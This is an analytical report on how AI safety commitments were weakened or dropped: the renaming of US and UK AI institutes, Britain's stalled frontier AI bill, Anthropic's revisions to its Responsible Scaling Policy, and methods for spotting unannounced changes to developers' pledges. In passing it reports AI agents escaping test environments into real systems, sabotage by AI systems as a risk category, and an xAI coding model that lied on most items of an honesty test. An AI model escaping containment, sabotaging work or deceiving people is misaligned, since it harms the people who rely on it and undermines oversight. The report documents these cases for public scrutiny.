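The American AI testing centre has changed its name twice. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* quotes a statement in which his department complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security". In autumn 2026 CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

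Only the 2025 change was a redefinition. The 2026 name followed Trump's order that agencies write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. For now, the order gives the new term the same legal meaning as the old one. The sentence describing the centre's role on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* page is also the same as in 2025, except that "SI" has replaced "AI".

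Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said its work would not change. But the government announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In the 2023 policy paper that introduced the institute, the government had included biased outputs in its planned tests.

The table compares the tasks each government announced in 2023 with those it announced in 2025. The American entries for 2025 come from the US Department of Commerce's list, part of which SSTI reproduces.

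| Task | American institute | British institute |
|---|---|---|
| Test advanced models with developers' cooperation | Kept | Kept |
| Study cyber, chemical and biological dangers | Kept, as a priority | Kept, as a priority |
| Study the loss of human control over AI | Not named in the 2025 list | Kept |
| Study harm to society | Dropped from the list | Bias dropped, but work on manipulation continued |
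| Develop standards for identifying AI-generated content | Dropped from the list | Never a main task |
| Help industry write voluntary standards | Kept | Not a main task in either year |
| Compare American and foreign AI, and look for hidden flaws in foreign models | Added | Not a task |
| Resist "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology | Added | Not a task |
| Study criminal uses such as fraud and child abuse images | Not a task | Added, with a joint Home Office team |

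Accounts differ on how much changed when the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) described a shift towards the potential of commercial AI, alongside continued safety testing. MacKenzie presented the change as a new name for the same core mission in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement from Americans for Responsible Innovation.

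CAISI's later work mostly supports the second reading. NIST lists guidance on the statistics of testing, a report on monitoring AI systems after release, and an agreement to help evaluate AI that the government buys. NIST says the centre has since published practices for handling incidents during training and testing. Anyone judging by the removal of "safety" from the centre's name would have wrongly expected the testing to stop.

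CAISI's new international task is more worrying, because it gives CAISI a reason to keep quiet about some results. CAISI is supposed to guard against unnecessary foreign rules, and if it finds a dangerous ability in an American model, a foreign regulator could cite the finding in support of a new rule. This does not prove that CAISI has withheld results. Readers can look for long gaps between its tests of American models and its publications about them.

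Britain had a reasonable argument for dropping bias from its work on advanced AI models. Few people can test whether these models could help someone build weapons, while other regulators already deal with discrimination by companies that use AI. But those regulators do not test advanced models before release, so the change would be a justified revision only if somebody else took on that work.

Official accounts of a body's purpose can also change. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Britain's AI minister, Narayan (2026), told Parliament that the government had set up the institute to understand the most advanced systems, strengthen "security and alignment" (making models act as intended) and inform policy. He did not mention bias or other harms to society. Someone who read only this summary would not know that the government had dropped anything, so a comparison has to start from the 2023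 paper.

An institute can lose the means to carry out its mandate even if the mandate itself doesn't change. The Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the United States from accessing leading American models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The British institute had resumed testing these models by October 2026, but it depends on voluntary cooperation and has no legal power to demand access.

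### The British law that never arrived

A law could give the institute that power. Britain's Labour government was elected in July 2024 on a manifesto that promised "binding regulation" of the few companies developing the most powerful models. But the King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the government's plans for the coming session of Parliament, said only that the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for these developers. The accompanying list of bills did not include one on AI.

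Ministers planned to consult the public before introducing a bill, but in November 2025 a member of the House of Lords was still asking when they would do either (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had thought a draft bill possible by April or May 2026 if the consultation began in late October, according to MLex's *UK businesses could see an AI bill by April 2026*. By January, ministers would not discuss a date. Narayan (2026) told an MP in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, that the government "does not speculate on legislation ahead of future parliamentary sessions".

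No such bill appeared in the new session. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records that in May 2026 Narayan told MPs the government was relying on the AI Security Institute, on private firms that check AI systems, and on "robust regulation at the point of use". Regulation at the point of use mostly covers the organisations that use AI, whereas the 2024 promise was about the companies that build it. When asked in the Lords that July about AI legislation, a minister pointed to a "regulation for growth Bill", according to Westminster Brief.

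Over the summer, AI agents broke out of test environments and got into real computer systems. Narayan gave the government's response in an update to Parliament on 7 September. He listed new security guidance, a cyber security bill and £115 million for work on biosecurity and AI incidents. He did not propose a law for frontier developers or mention the 2024 undertaking. The next day, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government would not support an MP's bill to ban superintelligent AI but was leaving room for narrower measures.

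The language became firmer in the autumn. In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) said, "We will legislate wherever necessary." Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

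A week later the government proposed adding a clause to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to help it investigate AI security incidents (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argued that the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems. If Smith is right, the government could keep part of its 2024 promise through a different bill. But much would depend on later regulations, and a power that ministers may use is weaker than a standing duty on developers.

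In November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, found that Britain still had no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI. It listed ten gaps, including the lack of legal powers to get access to models and to stop their deployment. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published on 1 December, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for international agreement on keeping humans in control of AI. He asked companies to be transparent and promised to pass the cyber bill, but did not announce an AI bill.

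A King's Speech sets out plans for one session, and that session ended without even a draft bill. Ministers did not tell Parliament in either the September update or the December announcement that they had changed their minds, or why. They can say that the speech promised only to "seek" legislation and gave no date. They could also argue that a law written in 2024 would have missed the dangers of 2026. On this evidence, the government appears to have quietly reversed its promise, although a bill in the current session would make this a long delay instead.

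The final table compares the cases. For the institutes and the British bill, the last column names people who could still reverse the decision.

| Method | Speed | Visibility | Who could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal of the US order | One day | High, but with no reason specific to AI | Trump alone, unless Congress had put the duties into a statute |
| Postponement of the EU's duties | Eight months from proposal to publication | High, though the permanent exemption is easy to miss | The European Parliament, or enough member states in the Council |
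| Postponement and repeal of Colorado's law | Almost two years from the first signature to the replacement | High | Either house of the legislature, or the governor with a veto that legislators did not override |
| Redefinition of the two institutes | Immediate once announced | High for the names, low for the dropped tasks | The responsible ministers, or a legislature that wrote the tasks into law |
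| Failure to introduce the British bill | More than two years so far | Low, because ministers announced no decision | Ministers, who control most of the time for bills in the Commons |

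## Judging an announced revision: Anthropic's pause commitment, 2023 to 2026

When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, it announced the change and published its reasons. People who had read the same documents still disagreed about whether the company had improved its policy or broken its promise. Anthropic had already changed the commitment several times, so the answer depends partly on which version a reader takes as the original.

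### Six tests for a revision

Six questions help to tell a justified revision from a withdrawal:

1. Does the change lower a safeguard that is already in place?
2. Does it remove a duty that would have applied later?
3. Was the event that triggers that duty near?
4. Is the reason new, or could the promise's maker have foreseen it?
5. Does something that outsiders can check replace the old promise?
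6. Did the maker tell or consult the people who relied on the promise?

The removal of a future duty is easy to overlook because it does not immediately make the models on sale less safe. An if-then commitment consists almost entirely of future duties, so a developer can give up most of the commitment without lowering any existing safeguard.

The timing of a withdrawal matters because such a promise requires little of a developer until its trigger is near. A developer that withdraws at that point has received credit for the promise without having to carry out the safeguard. This does not prove bad faith, since a developer also learns most about what a commitment involves as the trigger approaches. Its stated reason therefore needs checking too. If it cites a problem it knew about when it made the promise, it could have promised less at the time.

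Consultation matters more for fairness than for safety. A developer can make a good change and still wrong an employee who took the job because of the old policy.

The answers should not be added up into a score, because a developer that lowers a working safeguard for no good reason has withdrawn it, no matter how openly it explains the decision.

### The promise of 2023

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, released in September 2023, Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous organisms. ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 would cover models that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate on their own. Each level had its own security measures and deployment safeguards.

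In 2023, Anthropic committed to pause developing more capable models, or delay releasing them, "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the procedures for the models' safety level. It called the main ASL-3 requirements "difficult, binding constraints" that might start to matter within a year or two. But it also wrote that the framework would evolve, and planned to correct existing levels as it learned more. Both sides in the later dispute could therefore quote the 2023 text.

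In that text, Anthropic measured a model's danger against a baseline that excluded other companies' language models. It explained in a footnote that this was to avoid a "race to the bottom", and that another company's dangerous model would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous.

The policy did include an exception, which GovAI quotes. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help to stop it. Ordinary competition would not have qualified.

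### How the promise changed before 2026

Version 2.0, in October 2024, kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but broadened the exception. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then press the US government to regulate the danger. The exception no longer required a bad actor or an imminent catastrophe, so one careless competitor could be enough to trigger it. GovAI points out that this made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle, though the condition was in a footnote.

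Another change in version 2.0 was a justified revision. Anthropic extended the required interval between full rounds of tests from three months to six because it had found that the shorter interval led teams to prioritize frequent testing over better tests. It also disclosed that its latest round had been three days late. Anthropic learned of the problem with the shorter interval by carrying out the policy, and the new interval was as easy to check as the old one.

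Version 2.1, in March 2025, is harder to defend. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define its tests for ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model. In version 2.1 it dropped the general promise to define each level's tests in advance, arguing that dangerous capabilities do not develop in neat levels. It promised instead to review all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Less than two months later, it applied ASL-3 safeguards to a model for the first time.

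That model was Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released on 22 May 2025. Eight days earlier, version 2.2 had narrowed the security standard the model would have to meet. The standard was meant to stop outsiders and some insiders from stealing the model's weights. It had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but it now excluded all sophisticated insiders and everyone working under a foreign state's control.

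Anthropic called this a minor revision. It argued that someone who wanted help with a biological weapon was more likely to get past a model's safeguards than to steal the model, and that few employees could steal it. Both points may be right, but Anthropic could have made them in October 2024. It offered no replacement for the protection it removed, and it made the change days before the duty would have taken effect.

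How serious this was depends on what the old standard required, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about that. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the work on version 3.0, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that some colleagues took the standard to mean that even technically skilled employees with authorised access should be unable to steal the weights. He considers that goal unrealistic for the time available. If those colleagues were right about the standard, Anthropic removed a requirement just before it would have failed to meet it. If they were wrong, the company mostly clarified the text.

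Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic also wrote that it believed the safeguards were achievable with enough investment and planning. Nine months later it gave up the commitment, partly because it no longer believed this about the safeguards for the higher levels.

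### What version 3.0 changed

The table sorts the main changes in version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| What Anthropic did | Commitments affected |
|---|---|
| Removed | The general commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards; the duty to make a safety case for a model that could replace an entry-level researcher; radiological and nuclear weapons as risk categories; the continuing assessment of cyberattack abilities |
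| Moved to recommendations for the whole industry | Security against theft by states; a "strong argument", at each threshold, that the model will not make catastrophe significantly more likely |
| Kept | ASL-3 protections for chemical and biological weapons; the Responsible Scaling Officer; channels for staff to report breaches; a yearly outside check that the company follows its own procedures |
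| Added | Risk Reports; a Frontier Safety Roadmap; a category for sabotage by AI systems; commitments that depend on what competitors do |

Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report, an assessment of the dangers of its models, every three to six months. The report covers all public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. In each report, Anthropic must explain whether and why the benefits of its models justify their risks. It may argue that a model adds little to the danger that other companies' models already create. If that argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

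Outside experts must review a Risk Report only if it covers a "highly capable" model and its public version leaves out so much that readers cannot judge Anthropic's conclusions for themselves. For now, a "highly capable" model is one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. The reviewers receive an almost complete text and publish their comments.

The Roadmap lists safety goals, such as keeping central logs of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for signs of trouble. Anthropic may change these goals, but it promises to "strive to avoid" weakening a goal simply because the company cannot meet it.

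Anthropic did not remove every duty to pause. It still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations:

- It has built, or is about to build, a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. The duty lasts only as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can show that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic must then match their level of safety.

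Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any rival's safeguard that is clearly better and that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, but that effort would not necessarily include delaying a model.

These terms change what Anthropic must do when it lacks information about its competitors. Suppose three competitors are close to building a highly capable model, and Anthropic knows that two are careful but cannot tell whether the third is. The old clause required Anthropic to keep its safeguards high, because it had no evidence of a careless rival. It has no duty to match the careful ones under version 3.0, because it lacks strong evidence about all three. Anthropic expects that it will often not know enough to be sure which situation applies.

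### The amendments since February

Anthropic amended the policy four times between April and July 2026. In mid-November, Anthropic's policy page still showed version 3.4 as the latest.

| Version | Main changes | Effect on what Anthropic owes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 (2 April) | Defines the research threshold as a doubling of overall AI progress, not of researchers' productivity; states that Anthropic may pause whenever it sees fit | Probably slightly weaker, because a model is likely to double productivity first |
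| 3.2 (29 April) | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside review of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers; guarantees it regular briefings | Stronger |
| 3.3 (26 May) | Revises the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Depends on the new definition |
| 3.4 (8 July) | Revises the research threshold again; requires public reports to show where Anthropic has cut material; lets a report describe risks as of an earlier date; reduces the number of staff who must receive the full text | Mixed |

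The statement about pausing in version 3.1 clears up a misunderstanding but adds no commitment, because every company is free to pause. Anthropic said the threshold changes in both version 3.3 and version 3.4 "better track the threat model of concern". That explanation doesn't show whether a threshold became easier or harder to reach, so readers have to compare the marked-up texts.

### The case for dropping the pause

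Anthropic's main argument was that the danger from AI depends on what all the leading developers do. If one paused to build safeguards while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The company had hoped that capability thresholds would help with this problem. When a model crossed one, Anthropic would apply the safeguards itself and use the evidence to persuade governments and other developers to act. But the evidence turned out to be unclear. Anthropic reports that its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low. Passing them does not show that the risk is high, however. Anthropic also supported a large laboratory trial, but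 its results were ambiguous too, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards anyway, as a precaution. But a rival was unlikely to take on the same burden because of evidence that left Anthropic's own staff uncertain. The federal government had meanwhile shifted its focus to competitiveness and growth.

Anthropic also argued that one company might be unable to meet the requirements for later levels. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND describes SL5, its highest security standard, as "currently not possible". SL5 is meant to stop the most capable state hackers. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

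Karnofsky had pushed for the rewrite for about a year. He reports that Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the safeguards ready by then without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the company's models so severely that the effect would be much the same.

He also argues that the pause commitment gave people a reason to underestimate the risk. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of those thresholds, its own policy would have forced it to slow down or stop, with little public benefit. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that models were not dangerous enough to count, or that safeguards were on track. He does not think this led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions, but he expects staff to find it easier to be honest in a Risk Report,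 because a finding of high risk no longer forces a pause.

Karnofsky also says that impossible goals motivated people badly. The ASL-3 target for resisting jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) was difficult but achievable, and it led researchers, product teams and business partners to work together on something that many of them would otherwise have put off. When preparing for ASL-4, however, staff could try approaches that were unlikely to work, or make small improvements and hope the threshold was far away. Karnofsky thinks the Roadmap will work better because Anthropic chose goals that the people responsible believed they could reach.

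Karnofsky thinks that keeping the promise and using its competitor clause when the time came would have been worse than revising it. He doubts that anyone would have been alarmed, and he thinks other developers would have learned that a company can scrap a safety commitment as soon as it becomes inconvenient. He also opposes pausing as a warning to the world, at least under current conditions. He thinks that because the evidence is so ambiguous, Anthropic would seem to be raising a false alarm, and some rivals would see the pause as a chance to overtake it. He does not rule out a future pause, but he does not want the company to commit to one in advance.

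### The case against

Critics replied that people had relied on the policy as a binding promise. Some recalled Anthropic employees saying that it tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses, so that it could not give in to temptation later. Others said people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky answered that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom. But he accepted that people could easily get the impression of a binding commitment to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

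Critics add that a pause commitment matters only when pausing is both necessary and difficult, and that a promise its maker can rewrite at will gives no protection then. Anthropic removed its commitment just as its staff were finding it harder to rule out that a model had reached a threshold, and the people who made the decision stood to gain from the company's growth.

Karnofsky's point about incentives can also support the opposite conclusion. If staff felt pressure to declare models safe, the commitment had force inside the company. Anthropic could have reduced that pressure by giving outsiders the final say on whether a model had crossed a threshold. Dropping the commitment still leaves some pressure, since a report of high risk could worry customers and attract regulators.

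Critics also object that Anthropic treats politics as outside its control, when it has influence in Washington and could use it to make a coordinated pause more likely. They argue that if only collective action can keep AI safe, Anthropic should say so loudly and often. Karnofsky does write that "we can't leave this up to the companies", but one critic complained that the sentence was buried deep in a long post.

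Anthropic sets the new goals, grades its own progress and decides what to leave out of its public reports. It can release a model even if it has missed a goal or reported that the model is dangerous.

### GovAI's mixed verdict

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, started with a rather negative view of version 3.0 and became more positive as they studied it. They were writing in a personal capacity.

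They think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a pause commitment would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators, and keeping it would have credibly signaled danger. A Risk Report that admits to high risk would have neither effect. But this worried them less than it worried others, because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause and because the competitor clause had made the commitment conditional.

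GovAI then compares three options for Anthropic if it could not build adequate safeguards in time. It could pause and fall behind. It could keep the commitment and use the competitor clause, which would tempt it to argue that its model added little risk even when this was false. Or it could drop the commitment openly and add other measures. GovAI prefers the third option because it considers honesty about constraints better than a promise the company will not keep.

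This comparison is fair only if Anthropic had no other choices, and GovAI itself suggests some. Anthropic could have committed to minimum staffing or spending for its Roadmap goals, or required the board to approve the release of any model above a certain capability. Neither would have made it fall far behind. It could also have promised to work with outside reviewers, which would have encouraged organisations to take up that work.

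Williams and Freund value the Risk Reports most for covering internal models, which can be dangerous before any customer uses them. They knew of no other leading developer that explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. They worry most that other companies, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports. They conclude that whether the update does more good than harm depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react.

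### Applying the six tests

**Existing safeguards.** Anthropic did not weaken any existing protections, and it promised to maintain or improve its ASL-3 measures for chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals do. But its commitments became narrower. Version 2.2 also covered radiological and nuclear weapons and committed Anthropic to testing models for cyberattack abilities. Version 3.0 does neither, and GovAI found no explanation in the text. Anthropic may have continued this work, but the policy no longer requires it. Dropping the cyber commitment soon looked odd because Claude Mythos was skilled at cyberattacks.

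**Future duties.** Anthropic removed several future duties on any reading of the old text, but how much it removed depends on which earlier version is the baseline. The 2023 version contained a near-absolute duty to pause, with an exception only for extreme emergencies. Under version 2.2, Anthropic could already have escaped the duty by pointing to a careless rival. Version 2.2 is the right baseline for judging what Anthropic did in February 2026, but it is misleading for judging what happened to the original promise, because it leaves out the effect of the larger exception that Anthropic had added in 2024. A developer that weakens a commitment in stages will look better at each stage than it does over the whole period.

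**The trigger.** Of the two duties, the one closer to being triggered applied to a model that could replace an entry-level researcher. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level, but reported that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder. Reaching that level would not necessarily have forced a pause. Anthropic would have needed ASL-3 security, which it already had, and a written case that it had reduced the risks of a model with harmful goals to acceptable levels. It was already publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models.

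The expensive duty, security against theft by states, applied at higher thresholds that the company's leaders thought it might reach within two years. That was soon enough to affect planning, and the threshold for the written safety case was closer still. The argument about falling behind rivals explains why Anthropic dropped the security duty, but it is a much weaker explanation for dropping the written safety case, which would have been relatively cheap.

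Most of Anthropic's reason for the revision was foreseeable. In 2023, METR discussed what would happen if cautious developers slowed down and others rushed ahead, and Karnofsky worked with METR on the idea. Anthropic's footnote about other companies' models shows that it had considered the problem too. Anthropic also says it recognised from the start that it might be unable to meet some later requirements alone. It had hoped that governments would help by then.

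The change in politics was newer, but Karnofsky writes that he had not just discovered it and that design flaws were his main concern. Anthropic published version 3.0 in the same week as a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude, but he had been pushing for the revision since long before then.

Anthropic did learn from experience that its tests gave less decisive answers than it had expected, and that the threat of a pause put pressure on the people who interpreted them. These are good reasons to redesign the thresholds or bring in independent judges, but weaker reasons to drop the pause, because Anthropic had already found a workable response to ambiguous test results when it applied ASL-3 as a precaution.

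The claim that the requirements were impossible also needs qualifying. RAND's remark is about SL5, but version 2.2 required at least the ASL-4 security standard, which corresponds roughly to RAND's lower SL4. It only warned that more might be necessary. The evidence that the lower standard was impossible is mainly Karnofsky's judgement that Anthropic could not reach it in time without a drastic slowdown.

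Part of the replacement is easy to check. Anthropic published its first Risk Report with version 3.0 and its second on 14 August 2026, just inside the six-month limit. The second described the risks as of 15 July. Anyone can also compare successive versions of the Roadmap. In April, for example, Anthropic reported that it had launched its planned research projects on security and replaced that goal with more detailed ones.

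Outsiders cannot easily check whether the assessments are right. The Long-Term Benefit Trust's new power to request outside review could help, if the trustees use it. But even an excellent report only informs the public how dangerous a model is, while the pause commitment was supposed to keep the model from being trained or released.

Anthropic clearly told the people who relied on the pause commitment that it had changed, but only in a public announcement on the day the new policy took effect, with no public notice period. Before that, Karnofsky had sought private comments on drafts, and the board had to approve the change. Anthropic had also had plenty of time to correct the impression that the pause was unconditional, and GovAI faults it for failing to do so. While Karnofsky was arguing for the change inside the company, anyone deciding whether to work there could read in version 2.2 of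 the policy that the safeguards were achievable. Readers who took the 2023 warning about future changes seriously had less reason to complain, but that warning was about defining new levels and correcting existing ones, and gave little hint that Anthropic might drop the pause itself.

Anthropic therefore withdrew the pause commitment openly and with real reasons. The remaining dispute is whether the new policy serves the old purpose at least as well, which depends on what that purpose was. The 2025 text describes it as keeping risks below acceptable levels. Version 3.0 is weaker for that purpose because, outside chemical and biological misuse, it requires Anthropic to hold back a dangerous model only when the company is clearly ahead or all its close rivals are careful. Karnofsky sees the policy mainly as a way to make a company work harder on safety. The Roadmap may do that as well as the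 old policy did, and the best evidence will be what Anthropic does when a Roadmap goal would delay a product.

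## How to find changes that nobody announces

Anthropic announced the end of its pause commitment and gave its reasons, so critics could respond to them. In other cases, developers have quietly deleted pledges, missed their own deadlines or released models without the promised safety reports, leaving people outside the company to notice.

### The comparison

An outsider can look for such changes in seven steps:

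1. Find two dated copies of the policy, one from before the suspected change and one from after it. Public web archives hold many old versions.
2. Compare them line by line, using software that marks added and deleted text. If the company has rewritten the whole document, compare it subject by subject, because the software will mark everything as new.
3. Sort each change by kind. The main kinds are a deleted duty, a "will" that has become a "may", a missing number, a named body replaced by a vague one, and a narrower scope.
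4. Search the company's other documents for anything that has gone.
5. List every date the company has set itself and check what it published by then.
6. For each new model, check whether the promised reports appeared, when they appeared and whether they cover that model.
7. Ask the company about anything still unexplained, and record the answer with its date.

A company's own list of changes may be incomplete. When OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, the blogger thezvi warned readers in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* not to rely on the changelog in the framework's appendix because it left out some changes. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (models trained further for a particular purpose). Fortune reported his objection the day after the new framework appeared.

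Adler was still "overall happy" that OpenAI had updated the framework, and AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judged the new version clearly better, though underspecified. A policy can improve overall and still lose a duty, so it helps to record each change before judging the whole policy.

### Two frameworks, before and after

SaferAI, the research organisation behind the study by Stelling and colleagues, produced the most detailed published comparison. Its researchers scored the twelve frameworks from 0% to 100% on each of the 65 criteria. A firm promise ("we will") scored higher than a discretionary one ("we may consider"). Two researchers divided the first round of scoring between them, and two others then reviewed every score. The totals ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic.

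xAI and Google DeepMind published new versions during the study, so the researchers could apply the same criteria to the old and new texts. The table sorts most of the changes they found.

| Kind of change | Company | Before | After | Scores that fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty deleted | xAI | Outside experts test xAI's safeguards by attacking them | xAI "may" show vetted outsiders unredacted versions of its publications | Outside checks of safeguards, repetition of tests by outsiders, external audit |
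| Firm verb weakened | xAI | "Would" for commitments; notify law enforcement "immediately" | "May" throughout; "may notify" law enforcement | Outside checks of safeguards, external audit, handling of incidents, information sharing |
| Firm verb weakened | Google DeepMind | The safety case (the written argument that a model is safe enough) "will be updated" | It "may be updated if deemed necessary" | Monitoring of whether safeguards still work |
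| List replaced by a general phrase | Google DeepMind | Monitoring draws on four named sources, including attempts at misuse | "Post-market monitoring" | Monitoring of whether safeguards still work |
| Number removed | Google DeepMind | AI speeds up AI research substantially, "e.g. 2x", from 2020–2024 rates | It speeds research up substantially from "historical rates" | Definition of thresholds, definition of acceptable risk |
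| Thresholds merged | Google DeepMind | Two cyber thresholds with numerical benchmarks | One shared definition | Definition of thresholds, definition of acceptable risk |
| Named bodies replaced | Google DeepMind | The AGI Safety Council and two other named councils | "Appropriate governance function" | Advice and challenge to management |

The xAI versions date from February and August 2025, and the Google DeepMind versions are 2.0 and 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework. Google DeepMind also added a form of competitor clause, which lowered its score for defining acceptable risk. Stelling and colleagues list which scores fell but don't say by how much.

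Dropping the "2x" matters more than it seems. Under the old wording, an outsider could at least ask whether two years of progress at the 2020–2024 pace now took one. The new wording, "historical rates", gives no dates, so after several fast years the company could compare progress against a faster baseline.

Some changes strengthened the commitments. The new chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threshold is vaguer about what a model must be able to do, but its baseline does not depend on rivals' models. Version 3.0 also covers harmful manipulation.

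Anyone who compares only the verbs in xAI's February and August texts would overestimate what the company gave up in August. The February text used firm verbs, but it was a draft, and Dataconomy (2025) reported that it applied only to unspecified future models "not currently in development". It therefore required little of xAI at the time.

Stelling and colleagues warn that a company may change its text without changing what it does. It might strengthen its internal procedures while simplifying the public document, or drop a promise because it turned out to be badly designed. Neither company published reasons that would let outsiders tell whether this had happened. Deleting a duty is still a withdrawal, but the immediate effect on safety depends on whether staff carry on as before.

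### Deleted pledges

In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract, Google published a list of "applications we will not pursue". The list included weapons, and surveillance that violated international norms. In early February 2025 Google removed the list from its AI principles, and Bloomberg spotted the change within about a week.

Google revised its principles openly, and two executives published an essay at the same time arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security. But the essay did not mention that the list was gone, so readers needed the old page to notice the removal. Google did not restore the list and instead promised human oversight and respect for international law, which leaves Google to judge each military contract. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as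 capabilities grow* (2026), Max Tegmark, chair of the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, named Google among the developers now trying to work with the military.

Anthropic's deletion, a few weeks after Google's, is harder to classify. The company removed several of its 2023 commitments to the White House from its transparency hub, the part of its website that describes its safety practices. The deleted commitments included promises to share information about managing AI risks and to research bias. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks developers' promises, noticed the removal about a week later. According to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*, Anthropic appeared to have given no notice and had left up its Biden-era pledge on sexual abuse images.

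Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, then said the company still intended to honour the commitments, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). *Anthropic Removes Biden AI Policy Commitments* reported that the company also promised to add a section showing where its work matched them. If Clark was right, Anthropic removed only a record of the commitments, which still stood.

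When Anthropic updated the hub in July 2026, it named related commitments next to each area of work. These included the Seoul commitments and the White House pledge on sexual abuse images, but not the 2023 commitments. Anthropic may still have restored the 2023 commitments, because they could appear in the hub's separate list of voluntary commitments.

Anthropic keeps archived copies of the hub for each half-year since January 2025. Half-yearly copies can miss text that a company deletes between them, so an outsider watching for deletions needs more frequent copies.

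### Missed deadlines

When xAI published its draft framework in February 2025, it said it would produce a revised version within three months. It missed the 10 May deadline. The Midas Project pointed this out, and *xAI's promised safety report is MIA* (Wiggers, 2025) reported it on 13 May.

The company published the new version on 20 August, about three months late. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article from The Midas Project, puts the delay at six months, counting from February, when the companies that signed the Seoul commitments were due to publish their frameworks. Both figures are reasonable, but a record of a missed deadline should include the promise that set it.

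Stelling and colleagues note that the draft also contained specific capability thresholds, which xAI left out of the August version. In July xAI had released Grok 4, whose hacking abilities exceeded the thresholds in the draft. If xAI had kept the thresholds, outsiders could have asked what it was doing about a model that had already passed them. The timing does not prove that xAI removed them because of Grok 4, and the draft may not have covered that model.

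The August version did contain one clear limit. xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. About a week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that losing control of a model is arguably a greater danger when the model carries out tasks by itself, as coding models do.

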